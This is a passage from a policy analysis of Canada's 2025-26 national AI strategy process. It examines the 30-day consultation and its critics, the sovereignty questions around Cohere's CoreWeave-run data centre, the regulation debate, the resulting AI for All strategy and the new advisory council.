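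ISED was more candid in the section on the public's views, where it wrote that people were "divided" between optimism and scepticism. The conclusion leaves out much of this. Scassa noticed that respondents had asked for "meaningful regulation" and penalties, while ISED's conclusion emphasised regulatory clarity, certification standards and audits. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably already heading. The conclusion did keep one tougher demand, for strict liability laws, in a sentence about security.

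### The case against 30 days

Some of the strongest critics of the government's approach refused to take part, so their views are missing from these results. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA)'s open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation". About 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed it, including BCCLA, both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, and Ronald Deibert, director of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance. The letter was public by November 1, when the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) announced the centre's support, though one copy is dated November 6.

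The signatories asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they considered slanted towards business. They argued that it is complicated to judge whether an AI system's benefits justify the harm it does to people, the environment and democracy, and that groups with few staff could not do this properly in a month. Many of the communities AI harms most depend on such groups to speak for them. Some of the signatories had also taken part in an earlier consultation, on the failed AI bill AIDA, that they considered just as flawed, and they did not want to have their names attached to another.

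Scassa made a similar point about small businesses and people with heavy workloads at home or on the job. The 11,300 participants do not disprove it, because a consultation with a short deadline can attract a record number of responses and still exclude the people with the least time to respond.

The letter's organisers set up their own People's Consultation on AI and accepted submissions until March 15, 2026. They wrote a guide for holding small discussions at work or in the community and submitting the results. According to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026), they received 65 submissions and sent them to Carney, Joly and Solomon on March 30. Participants raised job losses, proposed taxing companies that gain from AI, and asked for human rights assessments of government systems. Sixty-five submissions is a small number, even allowing for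 those made on behalf of a group, and it suggests that more time alone does not bring in many more people. The submissions reached Solomon the day before he told reporters that the strategy was ready.

Solomon does not seem to have paid much attention to the letter, which was addressed to him. When Thériault asked him in February how many of the 160 signatories he had met, he replied that he didn't know who they were.

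### Anonymous answers and public records

MPs also worried that people could answer the survey anonymously. In December, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas of the Bloc Québécois asked how Solomon could be sure that foreign actors had not used it to influence Canadian policy. Thériault later added that anyone could have flooded it with AI-generated answers. Neither gave evidence that this had happened. Solomon replied that the process was open and that thousands of Canadians had taken part, but he did not explain how his department would have detected such interference. ISED does not mention any check for automated or duplicate responses in its account of the method.

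Blanchette-Joncas wanted the names of everyone who had contributed. Global News reported in December that Solomon had promised such a list, but in the transcript he avoids the question. In February he said he would not publish the names of 11,000 Canadians. That was reasonable, because publishing names would have discouraged private citizens from speaking freely, and anyone trying to manipulate the survey could have given a false one. Naming only the organisations, about 1,900 of the participants by ISED's percentages, would have shown the public more about who was lobbying for what, with little loss of privacy.

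Solomon handled the publication of the submissions better than he explained it. On February 2, he told Blanchette-Joncas that the public submissions were online. The MP checked during the hearing, found a summary and accused him of saying something untrue. Solomon replied that he had only ever said summaries, though in December he had promised to make all the submissions public. ISED did publish the responses, with names removed, in a dataset that ISED (2026) dates to February 2. Even Geist, writing that week, thought the department had released only the experts' reports in full. Scassa noted that outsiders could check the official summary only because ISED had published the underlying material so promptly, and she wanted other departments to do the same.

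Solomon defended the process mainly on the grounds of speed. He told MPs that AI moves quickly, and that AI tools had let his officials go through the public submissions in "eight days" instead of at least eight months. He gave no breakdown of either figure. The eight days presumably cover only the processing, since the Summary of Inputs was published 94 days after the consultation ended.

Saving months of clerical work is worthwhile, but it did little to speed up the strategy. If officials had read everything by hand and taken eight months, they would have finished around the end of June 2026, less than four weeks after the actual launch. The government also had time to give the signatories their extension. Solomon could not have known in October how late the strategy would be, but by December 3 he knew it would miss its first deadline, and he could have reopened the survey. If the consultation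 had closed on February 2, as the letter asked, and ISED had taken another 94 days to report on it, it would have published the results in early May, a month before Carney launched the strategy.

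## The aims the government set for its AI policy

The government launched the task force with five aims for the new strategy. It wanted to build the "strongest economy in the G7", secure Canada's digital sovereignty, get more of the economy to use AI, help Canadian AI companies grow, and strengthen public trust. Solomon's statement in the launch release, reprinted by Motion and Mechatronics, covers only the first three. The other two appear in the list of themes on which the government wanted advice.

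### Where the aims came from

The phrase about the strongest economy in the G7 comes from the mandate letter that Carney sent to all his ministers on May 21, 2025, and that the Prime Minister's Office published. It appears at the end of the last of the letter's seven priorities, which is about spending less on government operations. Carney did not say whether "strongest" means the fastest growth, the highest income per person or something else, so nobody can check whether he has achieved the goal.

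AI is a small part of the letter. Carney expected AI to help create new careers, and he wanted the government to deploy it "at scale" to become more productive. He treated protecting sovereignty as a job for the armed forces, border security and law enforcement. The letter does not mention digital sovereignty or AI safety.

The Liberal platform for the April 2025 election was more specific, with promises to make Canada the best place in the world to build data centres and to ensure "technological sovereignty", as quoted by the voter guide VoteMate. It offered smaller businesses a 20% tax credit on AI projects if they could show that they had added jobs, according to EY's *Canadian Liberal Party's 2025 election platform tax measures*. It also promised more money to turn research into products, a measure that the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Doubling commercialization funding to National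 Artificial Intelligence Institutes* (2025) costed shortly before the vote.

In his first speech as minister, on June 10, 2025, Solomon named four priorities: scaling up the AI industry, getting more people to use AI, ensuring that Canadians trusted the technology, and ensuring that they had sovereignty over it. He said he wanted to "champion our champions", meaning companies like Cohere (The Canadian Press, 2025). These four priorities and Carney's G7 phrase became the five aims of the launch.

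By September, Solomon was putting sovereignty first. According to The Canadian Press, he told the ALL IN conference that it was "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time" and that Canada should not be a "farm team" whose companies are bought by foreigners once they have grown. He spoke of trust mainly as a condition for adoption, since people who feared deepfakes and scams would not embrace AI.

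### Digital sovereignty and the Cohere data centre

Digital sovereignty can mean having data centres on Canadian soil, having Canadian companies own them, or preventing foreign governments from demanding the data or cutting off the service. Solomon's September remarks were mostly about the last. He said it was a "core principle" that sensitive data must be subject to Canadian law, and he wanted a digital economy that nobody else could turn off.

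The first investment under the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy did not clearly meet that standard. On March 20, 2025, two months before Solomon took office, the government finalized up to $240 million in funding for a $725 million Cohere project, which Government of Canada (2025) presented as a way to bring compute to Canada. Cohere would use the money to buy computing power for training its models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. The data centre would be in Canada, but Cohere's partner on it was CoreWeave, an American cloud company.

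Some Canadian data-centre operators objected that a federal program was helping a US rival. A senior official told The Logic that Cohere had chosen the operator and that the deal was probably a one-off. The official said no other Canadian AI firm was large enough to persuade a cloud company to build a new facility for it.

Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, took up the complaint at a hearing on February 5, 2026 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He called the $240 million a handout to a company based in New Jersey and asked why the government had not required a Canadian operator such as eStruxture, which had run 14 data centres. Solomon replied that the investment was in Cohere, which has its headquarters, jobs and intellectual property in Canada, and that it was not his place to tell chief executives how to run a business. Solomon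 called the investment "a matter of sovereignty" because it would let Canadians use Canadian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies use to build other AI products.

Cooper's term "handout" leaves out that Cohere gets computing power for the money. Solomon's answer was also weak, because a government that pays for a third of a project can attach conditions without running the company. He also did not say whether the government had known CoreWeave would benefit, although Cooper cited an ISED official who had discussed the firm's role with The Globe and Mail in December 2024.

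The centre's American operator, CoreWeave, also creates two risks that a Canadian location does not remove. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can use a court order to make a US company hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. For a centre that trains models, losing access may be the bigger danger, since the US government could restrict what CoreWeave provides to foreign customers.

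Task force members disagreed about how far to go in avoiding such risks. According to BetaKit, Ben Bergen wanted "as-Canadian-as-possible" computing under full Canadian legal control, and Louis Têtu wanted a "sovereign switch" so that no foreign company or country could turn the system off. Garth Gibson would have let international cloud providers help run national facilities. Olivier Blais warned against relying entirely on foreign infrastructure but thought Canada could not afford to rebuild everything itself.

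The government's new strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, set a standard that the CoreWeave deal would probably fail. It required sovereign infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law, and not to depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or cut off. But the government did not plan to apply this standard to all computing in Canada. It estimated that commercial users would need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and expected large cloud companies, many foreign, to supply much of it. The partnerships it was negotiating for sovereign data centres would provide 850 megawatts by then, about 15% of the total.

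In October 2026, Carney attached conditions to a federal equity investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The company must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The headquarters condition matters because Cohere had announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha in April (Karadeglija, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, 2026).

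Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called the stake a big step toward digital sovereignty. The stake gives Canadians part of a company that makes its own models. But the published conditions require only that the new infrastructure be in Canada, so Cohere could apparently hire CoreWeave again. Owning shares also doesn't protect anyone's data. The Walrus' *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025) argued that the government's partnership with Cohere could put data sovereignty at risk unless Canada adopted legal protections like those in the European Union.

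### How much to regulate

In his June speech, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and that regulating alone would be a "waste of time" because the United States and China would not accept limits. He said AIDA, the failed AI bill, was "not gone" but that the government had to re-examine it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, reported that Solomon was in no rush to revive the bill and that new rules would focus on privacy and data protection. In September, Solomon promised to modernize Canada's 25-year-old privacy law, with protections for children and against deepfakes.

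He also said in June that there would be no new large-scale consultation, although critics of AIDA had complained that the previous government drafted it without consulting civil society or experts. Less than four months later, ISED opened the largest consultation in its history, but it covered the whole strategy, and regulation was only a small part of it.

Scassa made this one of her main criticisms. Only one of the task force's themes, on safe AI and public trust, gave what she called an "offhand nod" to governance, and few members were experts in it. She wrote that one could be forgiven for thinking the strategy would be about everything except regulation. Her charge that ISED's summary reached a "convenient consensus" was part of the same argument. She considers certification, audits and AI literacy useful, but thinks they amount to soft law and self-regulation without a legal framework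 for accountability and oversight.

The best reply comes from Taylor Owen, a task force member who shared some of her concerns. On February 12, 2026, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that the group had few experts on governance or privacy and that he would not have designed the process this way. But he also said that Canada does not need a sweeping AI law, because it could get most of the protection it needs by reviving two other bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, and adding rules for AI to them. If he is right, Solomon could regulate AI without reviving AIDA, and a strategy that includes little about AI law would not necessarily mean weak protection.

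Other members disagreed about how much law was needed. Daniel Debow of Build Canada wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and no return of AIDA, because he thought complex regulation and the uncertainty around it would discourage companies from adopting AI. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted red lines around the most dangerous uses, and pointed to the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits some. She also proposed an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI.

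Doyin Adeyemi drew on the same European law for a list of "no go areas", and on a California law for rules to protect young people who use chatbots. Owen wanted a Digital Safety Commission that could take complaints and investigate harms. He also wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and wanted a human to review automated decisions with serious consequences.

Debow and Owen both wanted Canadians to use more AI but disagreed about what was stopping them. Debow worried that businesses were holding back because they did not know what the rules would be, while Owen worried that the public distrusted AI because there were so few rules. Both problems could exist at once, and a short, clear law might help with both, but it would have to leave out much of what Wells and Adeyemi wanted.

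### From the launch to AI for All

Before the AI for All strategy appeared in June 2026, Solomon had written "AI is for all" in a LinkedIn post inviting people to join the national sprint. Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy* (2025) quoted the post. The strategy kept four of the five launch aims and dropped the phrase about the G7.

| Aim at the launch | Main promises in AI for All |
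|---|---|
| Strongest economy in the G7 | A 3% gain in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion, with no date; up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 |
| Digital sovereignty | A public supercomputer by 2031; 850 megawatts of compute through partnerships by 2030 |
| Wider use of AI | Adoption by 60% of businesses by 2034, up from 12% |
| Growing Canadian companies | A $500 million growth fund that can take equity stakes; more federal purchasing from Canadian firms |
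| Public trust | Privacy and online safety laws; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute; a certification program |

Unlike the G7 slogan, the government's new targets can be measured, but some are imprecise. AI for All promises "up to" 250,000 new jobs in its list of outcomes and projects "over" 250,000 in a later chapter. The 60% adoption target is also ambiguous. The 12% figure comes from Statistics Canada and counts businesses that use AI to produce goods or services, while one version of the target counts those that "have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already tried generative AI, so a broad definition of adoption would make 60% much easier to reach.

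The 20% tax credit promised during the election does not appear in the strategy, which relies on loans, regional programs and existing tax breaks to get small businesses using AI. The three AI institutes, which also featured in the election promises, will get $130 million for commercialization. This is more than twice what the 2021 budget gave them for similar work, though the two sums may cover different periods.

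The biggest change was the emphasis on trust. Solomon had treated warnings about AI as excessive, but the strategy calls trust its "north star" and puts protecting Canadians first among its six pillars. At the launch, Carney spoke of deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and disinformation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Transcript*. The government still sought trust to encourage adoption, as Solomon had in his speeches, but it now promised more to earn it.

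The additions included laws to make chatbot interactions safe and to stop companies from misusing personal information for surveillance pricing, which means using what they know about a customer to decide what to charge. The launch release had mentioned neither. The government also promised to work on watermarks for AI-generated content, give every post-secondary student access to AI agents, and spend $200 million on a first "mission" to improve health care.

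Some of these measures resemble what task force members had asked for. Adeyemi wanted a chatbot law, for example, and Michael Bowling wanted to expand the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which will grow from 130 to nearly 200. But others were calling for the same things, and the strategy credits no measure to the task force. Solomon mentions the group once, in his foreword, as a source of "insights".

The government and Owen also explain the lack of trust differently. AI for All cites a survey that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust, and it promises free courses for everyone. Owen had told MPs in February that the problem was "not, then, a literacy gap". He argued that people had drawn reasonable conclusions from watching companies deploy AI without meaningful oversight, and 88% wanted stronger governance. The two low rankings do not show that poor literacy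 causes distrust. If Owen is right, the courses may teach people to use AI without increasing their trust in it.

CP24 (2026) reported that the plan lacked detail on how the government would protect Canadians from AI's harmful effects. Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The plan gives no date for the privacy or online safety bills, and it does not specify who would enforce them or what the penalties would be. It estimates how many jobs AI will create but not how many it will eliminate, though the government promises to "track and assess" the effects on work. The Liberals had already promised in their 2025 platform to track AI's economic effects in real time.

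Scassa's worry about soft law was also fairly well founded. The binding measures are in privacy and online safety law, roughly where Owen wanted them, but for AI systems in general the government offers standards, testing and a certificate to help buyers recognise trustworthy products. The strategy does not make the certificate compulsory. Even the rules on transparency were unsettled, and the government opened another public consultation on transparency on July 23, seven weeks after the launch (Government of Canada, 2026).

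The strategy includes more than $2 billion in spending, some of which the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The later investment in Cohere alone could come close to that amount, and is more than three times the size of the strategy's fund to back Canadian AI companies.

### Who advises now

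On October 2, 2026, Carney gave a new body, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, the job of advising on the new strategy, a role once meant for the Advisory Council on AI. *Carney names AI council to advance Canada's AI strategy* (Hislop, 2026) reports that the new council will advise on AI for All, including adoption, the growth of Canadian companies and control over computing infrastructure. The new council is closer to the prime minister than either the older council or the task force. Carney will "play an active role" in setting its agenda, according to *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

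*Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists the council's 13 members. Two of them, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, served on the task force, where both advised on scaling companies and attracting investment. None of the four task force members who advised on safe AI and public trust is on the council. The council does include Yoshua Bengio, who was already on both of ISED's standing panels, and Gillian Hadfield. *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026) describes Hadfield as a professor of AI governance and law, a field in which both Scassa and Owen had found the task force short of experts.
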